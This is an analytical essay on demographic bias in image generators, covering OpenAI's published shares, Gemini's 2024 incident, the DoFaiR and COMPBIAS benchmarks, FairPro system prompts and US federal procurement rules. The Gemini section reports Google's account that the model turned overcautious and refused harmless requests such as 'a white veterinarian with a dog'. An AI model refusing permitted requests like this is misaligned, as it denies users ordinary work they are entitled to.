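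OpenAI did publish measured shares in March 2025, when it replaced DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT with a new system called 4o image generation. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) compares the two on prompts for individuals, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", and on prompts for groups, such as three construction workers:

| Measure | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals: men | 86% | 79% |
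| Individuals: White | 90% | 67% |
| Individuals: Black | 0% | 19% |
| Individuals: light skin | 90% | 59% |
| Groups: men | 61% | 56% |
| Groups: White | 81% | 64% |
| Groups: Black | 3% | 21% |
| Groups: light skin | 88% | 62% |
| Individual prompts that gave more than one gender in 20 images | 35% | 46% |
| Individual prompts that gave more than one race in 20 images | 52% | 85% |

The mix of races and skin tones became much broader, but the gender balance in images of individuals improved only slightly. For 54% of the prompts for individuals, 4o image generation drew the same gender 20 times in a row. A model that drew men 95% of the time would include at least one woman in 64% of sets of 20 images, so the gender ratio for many of the prompts must have been more lopsided than that.

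OpenAI's other measure leads to the same conclusion. Shannon entropy is 0 if every image shows the same group and 1 if the groups are equally common. For two groups, with p as the share of one of them, it is

entropy = −p · log₂(p) − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

For gender in pictures of individuals, 4o image generation scored 0.27, up from 0.17 for DALL·E 3. A score of 0.27 corresponds to a split of about 95:5, whereas the pooled split of 79:21 would score 0.74. OpenAI probably calculated entropy for each prompt and averaged the results, which would explain the difference. If so, some prompts gave almost all men and others almost all women, which the pooled share doesn't show.

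The DALL·E 3 column is surprising because OpenAI had supposedly tuned the service to make its descriptions of people more diverse. OpenAI says DALL·E 3 ran through a tool call, which suggests that a chat model wrote the prompts in this test too. Either the diversity instruction had changed by 2025 or it had little effect on these prompts. Bonna and colleagues also found that DALL·E 3 drew almost only White men for headlines about career success.

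The later test leaned toward men, while most of the people generated in the early trial were women. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the trial used whatever its users typed and the later test used a fixed set of prompts that included jobs. The mix of requests can change whether a service generates more men or more women, even if the model stays the same.

### Which of these models use diffusion

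DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 are diffusion models, but OpenAI says 4o image generation is *autoregressive*. An autoregressive model produces an image piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, as a language model does with text. The newsletter Interconnects guessed that a diffusion model then finishes the picture, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed this.

Prompt rewriting works with either kind of model, whereas Fair Diffusion can't steer a purely autoregressive one, which has no noise estimates to adjust.

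OpenAI changed the whole image model, which also makes it harder to credit the 2025 improvement to prompting. Its published figures don't separate the effect of any hidden instruction from that of the new model. OpenAI also planned further improvements through more diverse examples in post-training, which would alter the weights.

OpenAI has published less about demographics since then. Its *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, and its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), released in September, concentrate on blocking harmful images. Neither reports demographic shares or states whether the model uses diffusion. The Next Web's *OpenAI's new image model reasons before it draws* (2026) reported that DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 were due to be retired on 12 May 2026. Most published tests of OpenAI's prompt rewriting therefore concern discontinued models.

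Images 2.0 has a "thinking mode" that could make demographic control easier. It can search the web, reason about a prompt and produce several images from one request. In principle, it could check who took part in a historical event or vary the people across a batch. OpenAI hasn't published tests of either use.

*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* is an outside audit of GPT Image 1.5, which OpenAI released after 4o image generation and before Images 2.0. The audit used four prompts, with 400 images for each. Men made up 99.2% of the people for "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual" and 63.7% for "a person", but only 27.5% for "someone". Overall, 70.6% of the people were men, and 96.9% were classified as white.

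These results look much less racially diverse than OpenAI's 2025 figures, but the models, prompts and classifiers all differed. The audit also accessed the model through an API, where any instructions in the ChatGPT app might not apply.

### Gemini in February 2024

Google's attempt to diversify images failed much more publicly. In early February 2024, it added image generation to the Gemini chat app, using the Imagen 2 model. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) recounts that within about three weeks, users were sharing pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and Gemini seemed to refuse requests for images of white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*.

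The next day, Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), he named two failures:

1. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range".
2. The model had become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

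The first failure explains the Viking images, and the second probably explains at least some of the refusals to draw white people. The two failures need different fixes, because better historical knowledge could help with the first but wouldn't make a model answer a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog", one of the prompts that Raghavan said Gemini should follow exactly.

Raghavan doesn't specify what the tuning involved. It could have been a standing instruction, a program that rewrote prompts, further training or some combination of these. Gemini is therefore good evidence of what happens when a service diversifies the wrong prompts, but weaker evidence about hidden text instructions.

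Google promised to improve the feature significantly and test it extensively before turning it back on. By January 2026, a later Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, was generating people again. In the same audit that tested GPT Image 1.5, 93.7% of the 1,600 people in the model's default images were classified as women and 95.9% as white, with no one classified as Black or Asian.

The classifier, DeepFace, makes mistakes on race, so the zeros may not be exact. The audit found a strong skew in Google's model after the incident. But it tested the model through Google's cloud service rather than the Gemini app and used no historical prompts, so it doesn't show whether the app had stopped diversifying historical figures.

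### Deciding which prompts to change

Before a program adds a group to a prompt, it has to decide whether the prompt leaves the group open. There are three cases:

| Prompt | Who decides the group | What the program should do |
|---|---|---|
| "A person walking a dog" | Nobody has decided | Draw from the target shares |
| "A white veterinarian with a dog" | The user | Leave the group alone |
| "The Founding Fathers of the United States" | History | Leave the group alone or use the facts |

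A program can often recognise the second case by searching for words such as "white" or "female". The third case requires knowledge of the subject. "The Founding Fathers" doesn't mention race, so a program that only searched for such words would classify the prompt as neutral and apply the usual target shares.

This mistake is worse with an image model that follows prompts well. If the program adds "Black" to a request for a Viking, a model with a high steering success rate will usually draw a Black Viking, while one with a lower rate might ignore the added word.

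Even a small error rate matters in a large service. Suppose a service receives a million requests for images of people each day, the historical setting determines the demographics of the people shown in 2% of them, and the program recognises 95% of those cases. It would apply the wrong target to 1,000 requests a day. A rule that applied targets more cautiously would reduce these errors but leave more neutral prompts with their default skew.

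OpenAI tested for this fault in 2025 with prompts for people whose demographics should not vary, such as "The founding fathers". The people had the expected attributes in 92% of DALL·E 3's images and 97% of those from 4o image generation. OpenAI didn't publish the number of prompts. The test also covers only demographically uniform groups, so it doesn't measure whether a model gets the mix right for an event that involved several demographic groups.

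OpenAI makes an exception when a user explicitly asks for something inaccurate, so it expects the model to draw a female pope if the user requests one. The service is at fault for making the change without being asked.

### DoFaiR: measuring the loss of accuracy

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces DoFaiR, a benchmark for measuring how much diversity phrases reduce historical accuracy. It has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each entry lists an event, a role in it, the groups who took part and the most common group.

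GPT-4o suggested the events and roles. A program then retrieved Wikipedia passages, which GPT-4o used to label who had taken part. Two annotators checked 130 entries and found about 93% of the labels correct.

The researchers asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 to draw the faces of people in each role. They then repeated the request, adding either ENTIGEN's "irrespective of" phrase or "from diverse racial groups", with the wording adapted for gender. They left out Gemini because Google had paused its generation of images of people.

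FairFace labelled the faces in each picture. The main score is the percentage of possible groups that the picture correctly includes or leaves out. Suppose only White people took part in an event, but the picture shows White, Black and East Asian people. The picture is wrong about two of FairFace's seven race labels, so it scores 5/7, or 71%. It also has a surplus of two groups.

These are DALL·E 3's results with ENTIGEN's phrase. The surplus is the average number of groups in the picture minus the number who took part:

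| Prompt | Race: accuracy | Race: surplus groups | Gender: accuracy | Gender: surplus groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity phrase | 64.9% | 1.3 | 78.4% | 0.10 |
| ENTIGEN's phrase | 56.4% | 2.2 | 69.7% | 0.42 |
| Phrase plus step-by-step reasoning | 62.9% | 1.6 | 71.8% | 0.45 |
| Phrase plus facts from a language model's memory | 60.9% | 1.8 | 78.1% | 0.21 |
| Phrase plus facts from Wikipedia | 69.5% | 1.0 | 79.3% | 0.02 |

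The phrase lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by between eight and nine points for both race and gender. The other phrase reduced race accuracy almost as much, to 56.6%. Averaged over the two phrases, about 35% of the race cases and 26% of the gender cases became both more diverse and less accurate.

Even without a diversity phrase, DALL·E 3 was wrong about roughly 2.5 of the seven racial groups in each picture, an accuracy of 64.9%. Adding the phrase raised this to about three. Some of these errors probably come from FairFace. OpenAI's rewriting may also have affected the prompts that were meant to be unmodified.

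Wan and colleagues' headline figure is that the phrases increased the gap between depicted and actual diversity by 182%, the average of a 57% increase for race and a 307% increase for gender. This figure makes the effect sound larger because the gender gap started very small, so even a moderate change in the pictures was a large percentage increase.

Stable Diffusion lost less accuracy. ENTIGEN's phrase lowered Stable Diffusion's race score from 63.7% to 60.8% and its gender score from 71.8% to 70.7%. For the second phrase, the table lists identical gender results for Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 3 on all four measures, so at least one of those rows was probably copied by mistake.

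### How well looking up the facts worked

Wan and colleagues tried to restore the lost accuracy by giving DALL·E 3 historical facts along with the diversity phrase. In one version, a language model described the participants from what it had learned in training. In the other, a program retrieved Wikipedia passages and a language model turned them into instructions for the picture.

With ENTIGEN's phrase, the Wikipedia version recovered all the lost accuracy and raised race accuracy about 4.6 points above the original level. With the other phrase, it recovered all the lost race accuracy but left gender accuracy about one point below the original. Facts from the language model's memory improved accuracy less consistently.

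Prompting the language model to reason step by step was not enough. In some cases, it correctly inferred that only men had taken part, then planned ways to include women because the prompt included a diversity instruction. The instructions have to make clear that historical facts take priority over diversity.

The benchmark probably makes the Wikipedia method look better than it is, because the researchers retrieved the facts with the same kind of search they had used to create the answer key. If Wikipedia or the search left out a group, the method and the answer key could share the mistake.

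The surplus score also hides some errors. With Wikipedia facts, the average gender surplus was only 0.02, but gender accuracy was 79.3%. Pictures with too many genders must have offset pictures with too few.

The biggest gap is that DoFaiR contains only historical events. The remedy made pictures of those events more accurate partly by making them less diverse, which is the right result there. A public service would also need to show that the same system still produces diverse images for prompts such as "a doctor" or "a person walking a dog". It would also have to pay for the extra search, although it could skip that step for prompts with no historical setting.

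### Should a service change the prompt?

OpenAI and Google intervened mainly because a neutral prompt doesn't produce neutral pictures. Raghavan argued that Gemini has users all over the world, and that someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. OpenAI said it aimed to balance "authentic representations, user preferences, and inclusivity", and that there was no single correct mix.

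Leaving the prompt unchanged is also a choice, because the model will then repeat its default. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* argues that these defaults affect who is visible and can reinforce existing inequality. That objection is strong when a model draws 1,600 people and almost all of them look white, but it leaves open whether the target should be equal shares or population statistics.

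Other critics object to the secrecy. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute told New Scientist that the public can't easily judge a model's quality or inherited biases when its developer hides how it works. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on "Shadow Prompting"* calls hidden changes to prompts "a unique exercise of power over well-meaning users". Its example is OpenAI replacing the names of political leaders with generic descriptions, but the same argument applies to hidden changes involving race and gender.

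Showing the rewritten prompt would answer much of this objection. Someone who asked for Vikings could see that the service had added "Black", remove the word and try again. Researchers could also tell whether a skewed result came from the rewriting or from the image model. Disclosure wouldn't stop the first picture from being wrong, and many users would never read the altered text, so a service would still need a good rule for when to rewrite prompts.

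Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford criticized the DALL·E 2 change for a different reason, calling it "a sticking plaster" that makes the system seem less biased while leaving the culture behind the training data unchanged. She is right that adding a hidden word to a prompt doesn't change society or the model, but it can still change what users see, which matters if the pictures reinforce stereotypes.

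Complaints about historical accuracy are strongest where the facts are clear, and much weaker for a modern, neutral prompt such as "a doctor". No fact determines that doctor's gender, and default images often don't match the workforce either. A service could stop altering historical figures and still diversify pictures of unnamed doctors.

### The US executive order

The Gemini pictures later became part of the case for a US government policy. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It cites a major AI model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order names no model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links its examples to 2024 cases involving Gemini and Meta's Imagine.

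The order attributes the images to training that put diversity ahead of accuracy. Google says it wanted to show a range of people for ordinary prompts but failed to make an exception for historical ones. Both explanations fit the images, but they lead to different remedies. If Google's is right, a better rule for exceptions would be enough, but the order objects more broadly to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs".

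Federal agencies may buy only language models that satisfy two principles:

- **Truth-seeking:** the model must answer factual questions truthfully and prioritise historical accuracy.
- **Ideological neutrality:** developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the output, unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them.

The order applies to government purchases and doesn't regulate what companies offer the public. It defines a language model as one that generates natural-language responses, so it doesn't automatically cover a separate image model. Agencies can decide whether to apply the principles to other kinds of AI, with guidance on what to consider.

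A language model that rewrites image prompts could still fall under the order, because the rewritten prompt is text. If an agency treated a diversity instruction as an ideological judgment, hiding it would be riskier for the vendor than disclosing it. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt, and the order directs officials to avoid requiring model weights where practicable.

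The White House budget office issued the implementing guidance in December 2025 in a memo by its director, Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memo directs vendors seeking federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias (Washington Examiner, *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*). Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies (Digital Policy Alert, *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*).

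Critics object to the policy for different reasons. A. Prince Albert, a civil rights advocate who teaches at Georgetown's law school, told theGrio that the policy would "hardwire outright biased technologies" into government services (*Trump signs executive order targeting his latest DEI victim*, 2025). Hickok (2026) criticised the memo more narrowly, for letting vendors evaluate themselves and giving existing contracts too little scrutiny.

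The General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted an AI contract clause that drew complaints from Microsoft, Nvidia, Palantir and others. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that their concerns included the "unbiased AI principles" and the possible exclusion of open-source AI.

The agency issued its contract language on 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reported that the language included some changes industry groups had requested and took effect on 19 October. Later that month, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials guidance on the two principles, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

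## FairPro: system prompts in models that rewrite their own input

OpenAI used a separate chat model to rewrite prompts for DALL·E 3, but many newer image generators have a language model built in. Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba, uses Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also accepts images. SANA 1.5 uses Google's Gemma 2, and FLUX.2 uses Mistral Small. In these three models, the language model does the job that CLIP's text encoder does in Stable Diffusion 1.5.

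CLIP receives only the user's words, whereas a built-in language model usually receives a system prompt as well. Qwen-Image's default system prompt is an instruction to describe the image, detailing "color, shape, size, texture, quantity, text, and spatial relationships". SANA's is an instruction to write an "Enhanced prompt" with more visual detail. Neither includes an instruction to choose a gender or ethnicity.

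Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, describe the process with two formulas:

e = f(u; s)

x = g(e, ε)

The language model f reads the user's prompt u along with the system prompt s and produces the embedding e. The image generator g turns e and the random starting noise ε into the picture x. A different system prompt gives a different embedding, so it can change who appears in the picture even if the user types the same words.

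### How a gender enters the request

Some systems write out a longer prompt before they draw anything. A gender can then enter in four steps:

1. The user types "a home health aide".
2. The program adds an instruction to describe the scene in more detail.
3. The language model writes a long description and fills in what the user left open. In one of Park and colleagues' examples, the aide became "a professional woman in her late 40s".
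4. The image generator receives the gender and age as if the user had requested them.

The same language model used "he" for a cab driver and described an aircraft mechanic as a middle-aged man. If the program reuses one description for a whole batch of images, a single pronoun can determine the gender of the people in all of them.

Qwen-Image and SANA can skip the written description because their image generators take the language model's internal numbers directly. The language model calculates the numbers for each word from all the words before it, including the system prompt, so an instruction in the system prompt can move "a botanist" closer to "man" or "woman" without producing a new sentence. The change is harder to disclose because there is no rewritten prompt to show the user.

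### Eight models and 1,024 prompts

Park and colleagues compared four generators that have a built-in language model (SANA 1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2) with four that use older text encoders (Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, FLUX.1-dev and FLUX.1-Kontext). Their benchmark, COMPBIAS, has 256 prompts at each of four levels:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| 1. Occupation | "A botanist" |
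| 2. One attribute added | "An Asian botanist" |
| 3. An activity added | "An Asian botanist is listening to music" |
| 4. Expanded | A long description that a language model writes from the level 1 prompt |

The researchers generated ten images per prompt, or 10,240 per model. They used Llama 3.2, a language model that accepts images, to label gender, age, ethnicity and body type, leaving out any attribute that the prompt stated.

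Their bias score is the fairness discrepancy, which measures the distance from equal shares on a scale from 0 to 1. With the usual definition and k groups, it is

score = √(alignment error) / √(1 − 1/k)

where the target in the alignment error is 1/k for every group. There were three gender categories, which affects how to read the numbers. Ten images with five men and five women score 0.50, because the third category is empty. Eight men and two women score 0.72, nine and one score 0.85, and ten men score 1. Chance matters too. If the researchers scored each prompt separately, a generator that chose equally among all the groups would still score about 0.3 with ten images.

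The models with a built-in language model had higher average bias scores at every level, and Qwen-Image had the highest, but these models also matched the prompts better. Bias scores rose from level 1 to level 2, so stating one attribute seemed to make the others more stereotyped. For example, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair.

The gap between the two kinds of model is small and depends on which model assigns the labels. With InternVL3, SANA and Qwen-Image scored 0.862 and 0.867, while the four older designs scored between 0.806 and 0.842. With GPT-4o, FLUX.1-Kontext, which has no built-in language model, scored 0.886, above SANA's 0.859.

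The models also differ in their training images, size and design, so this comparison can't show that the language model causes the extra skew. *EmergencyBias* (2026), which tested newer models on emergency and everyday scenes, ranked the models differently. FLUX.1-dev had a bias score of 36.7, nearly the same as Qwen-Image-2512, a later Qwen-Image release, at 37.1. FLUX.2-pro, from the newer FLUX generation, was less skewed than FLUX.1-dev, with a score of 24.4.

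### With and without the system prompt

Removing the system prompt from a single model is a better test, because everything else stays the same. Park and colleagues did this for Qwen-Image and SANA. The table also includes FairPro, their remedy, which replaces the default system prompt with a new one for each request. Lower scores are better:

| Model and system prompt | Gender | Age | Ethnicity | Body type | Average |
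|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image, default | 0.925 | 0.978 | 0.826 | 0.878 | 0.902 |
| Qwen-Image, none | 0.917 | 0.966 | 0.809 | 0.866 | 0.890 |
| Qwen-Image, FairPro | 0.816 | 0.958 | 0.741 | 0.859 | 0.844 |
| SANA 1.5, default | 0.906 | 0.946 | 0.828 | 0.823 | 0.876 |
| SANA 1.5, none | 0.916 | 0.942 | 0.799 | 0.811 | 0.867 |
| SANA 1.5, FairPro | 0.771 | 0.933 | 0.709 | 0.745 | 0.790 |

Removing the system prompt lowered the average by only about 0.01 on each model and made SANA's gender score slightly worse. The default system prompt therefore seems to cause little of the skew. Most of it must come from what the language model and the image generator learned in training.

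The evidence from inside the models looks stronger at first. Park and colleagues measured how much closer an occupation's embedding was to male words than to female words:

lean = cos(male words, occupation) − cos(female words, occupation)

With the system prompt, the average embedding similarity was 0.712 to male words and 0.682 to female words, a difference of 0.030. Without it, the averages were 0.705 and 0.692, a difference of 0.013. The difference more than halved, but the people in the pictures hardly changed, so a shift in the embedding doesn't necessarily change the image.

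They also had the language model write out its interpretation of neutral prompts. The text often contained gendered words, but far fewer when they removed the system prompt. The demographics in this decoded text agreed with those in the images 64% of the time. Without a figure for chance agreement, this is weak evidence of a link. If three-quarters of the descriptions and three-quarters of the images were male, they would agree on gender 62.5% of the time even if they were unrelated. The decoded text is also only a probe, since the image generator doesn't necessarily receive it.

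A 2026 abstract of *Aligned but Stereotypical?* calls system prompts "an important pathway" for demographic bias. I think the removal test supports a weaker claim, at least for these two default prompts.

The causal evidence is better for systems that write out a new prompt. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied how DALL·E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT Image 1.5 rewrite prompts. They gave original prompts and GPT Image's rewritten versions to two open image models, SDXL Lightning and FLUX.2-dev. Only the prompt text differed, and the rewritten prompts produced more stereotyped pictures. The test covered depictions of the US, the UK, Australia and India rather than gender, but a rewriter that adds a word like "he" could affect pictures in the same way.

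### A new system prompt for every request

FairPro keeps the language model's ability to add detail but changes its instructions. It works in three steps:

1. The program gives the user's prompt to the built-in language model and asks it to think step by step about which stereotypes might fill the gaps.
2. In the same reply, the language model writes a new system prompt that encourages variety in whatever the user left open and keeps whatever the user stated.
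3. The program replaces the default system prompt with the new one, and the model generates the image from the user's original words.

For "A female data engineer", the person should stay female while her age, ethnicity and body type can vary. FairPro needs no training and doesn't change the image generator. The extra language-model call takes about 1.6 seconds, which adds 5% to the generation time on Qwen-Image and 23% on SANA, a much faster model. FairPro needs access to the system prompt, so the operator of a closed service could use it but its customers couldn't.

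### How much FairPro changes

FairPro lowered the average bias score from 0.902 to 0.844 on Qwen-Image and from 0.876 to 0.790 on SANA. Gender and ethnicity improved most, but a strong skew remains. The gender scores it reached, 0.816 and 0.771, are typical of sets in which eight or nine out of ten people have the same gender. On TIBET, an independent set of prompts, the average fell by 0.026 on Qwen-Image and 0.046 on SANA.

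FairPro barely changed the results for age, perhaps because of the target rather than the method. The study's word lists divide age into baby, child, teen, adult and elderly. If the labels used the same groups, equal shares would require a fifth of botanists to be babies. Park and colleagues recognised the problem and tried young, middle-aged and older adults instead, but FairPro still made almost no difference on Qwen-Image (0.728 before, 0.727 after).

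One of the larger reported improvements is probably inflated by a printing error. For expanded prompts on Qwen-Image, with InternVL3 as the judge, the printed average falls from 0.908 to 0.803. The four attribute scores in the row with the 0.803 figure average 0.853, which makes the improvement about half as large.

The researchers also compared several alternatives on the neutral occupation prompts. The match is a CLIP score, so higher is better:

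| Version | Qwen-Image bias | Qwen-Image match | SANA bias | SANA match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.277 | 0.857 | 0.275 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.277 | 0.872 | 0.275 |
| FairPro without the user's prompt | 0.849 | 0.277 | 0.842 | 0.273 |
| FairPro without step-by-step thinking | 0.823 | 0.273 | 0.816 | 0.269 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.277 | 0.746 | 0.262 |
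| User's prompt rewritten, default system prompt | 0.850 | 0.293 | 0.862 | 0.308 |

The fixed instruction made both models slightly more skewed, much as ENTIGEN's fixed phrases sometimes did. FairPro worked better when the language model received the request and checked for stereotypes specific to it.

Rewriting the user's prompt hardly helped, but the rewriting was weak. One example turned "A doctor" into "A healthcare professional in diverse settings", which varies the location but doesn't specify the person's demographic group. FairT2I names a group in the prompt, so this result isn't evidence against that approach.

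Qwen-Image followed prompts about as well with FairPro as without it. On SANA, where FairPro reduced bias most, prompt fidelity fell by about 5%. Scores on GenEval, a test of whether images contain the requested objects, colours and arrangements, fell by 0.003 or less on both models. FairPro therefore doesn't damage ordinary image generation, but GenEval is a poor test of its effect on pictures of people.

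Images made with FairPro also varied more in clothing and background. Park and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it would be an off-target change for a publisher who wants ten matching portraits of different people.

### Less skew, but no control of the ratio

FairPro does not let an operator set a target share, such as 30% women. The method encourages variety, and equal shares serve only as the standard for scoring the finished images.

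Writing "30% women" into the system prompt would fail for the same reason as ENTIGEN's phrases. The model makes each image separately, and FairPro doesn't track how many women have already appeared. The experiments fixed the language model's random seed, so all ten images for a prompt probably shared one system prompt and one embedding. If so, only the starting noise determined who appeared in each image.

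FairPro therefore reduces skew, and is closer to ENTIGEN than to FairT2I. A program could add control over demographic ratios by sampling a demographic group for each image and naming it in the system prompt, or by labelling finished images and adjusting later requests. Park and colleagues did not test either approach.

### Tests on current models

Nobody seems to have published an independent test of FairPro yet. The closest is by Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *IMPLICIT-Bench*, who tested a related method on Qwen-Image. They collected 1,831 scenes that tend to evoke a known stereotype and had a separate language model rewrite each neutral prompt to be less stereotypical. The model that rewrote the prompts also rated how stereotyped each image was, from 0 to 5, and whether it still matched the neutral prompt:

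| Information given to the rewriter | Stereotype rating | Images matching the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 3.39 | 87.5% |
| The prompt only | 3.01 | 76.4% |
| The prompt and the stereotype it evokes | 2.60 | 80.4% |

When the rewriter wasn't told what the stereotype was, it often failed to address it. For example, it turned "A mover helping with relocation" into a professional mover in work attire. When told that the stereotype was about gender, it added "regardless of gender". FairPro may have the same weakness, because it relies on the language model to find the stereotype by itself. But the results may not carry over, because FairPro rewrites the system prompt and has the model think step by step.

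The newest commercial generators also had strong defaults on these scenes. GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. Dai and colleagues chose the scenes because Qwen-Image drew them stereotypically, so these ratings don't represent ordinary prompts.

The results for explicit requests matter more for controlling a ratio. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's default images showed the stereotype, requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time. Requests for its opposite succeeded only 54% of the time and produced the stereotype 31% of the time. The prompt "A woman mover helping with relocation" produced a man in every sampled image.

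At those rates, a program that requested the stereotype and its opposite equally often would get the stereotype in about 64% of images and the opposite in roughly 27%, with most of the rest showing neither clearly. The problem also occurs with older text encoders. On Stable Diffusion 3, the success rates for the two requests differed by 58.6 percentage points in the most stereotyped scenes, compared with about 44 on Qwen-Image.
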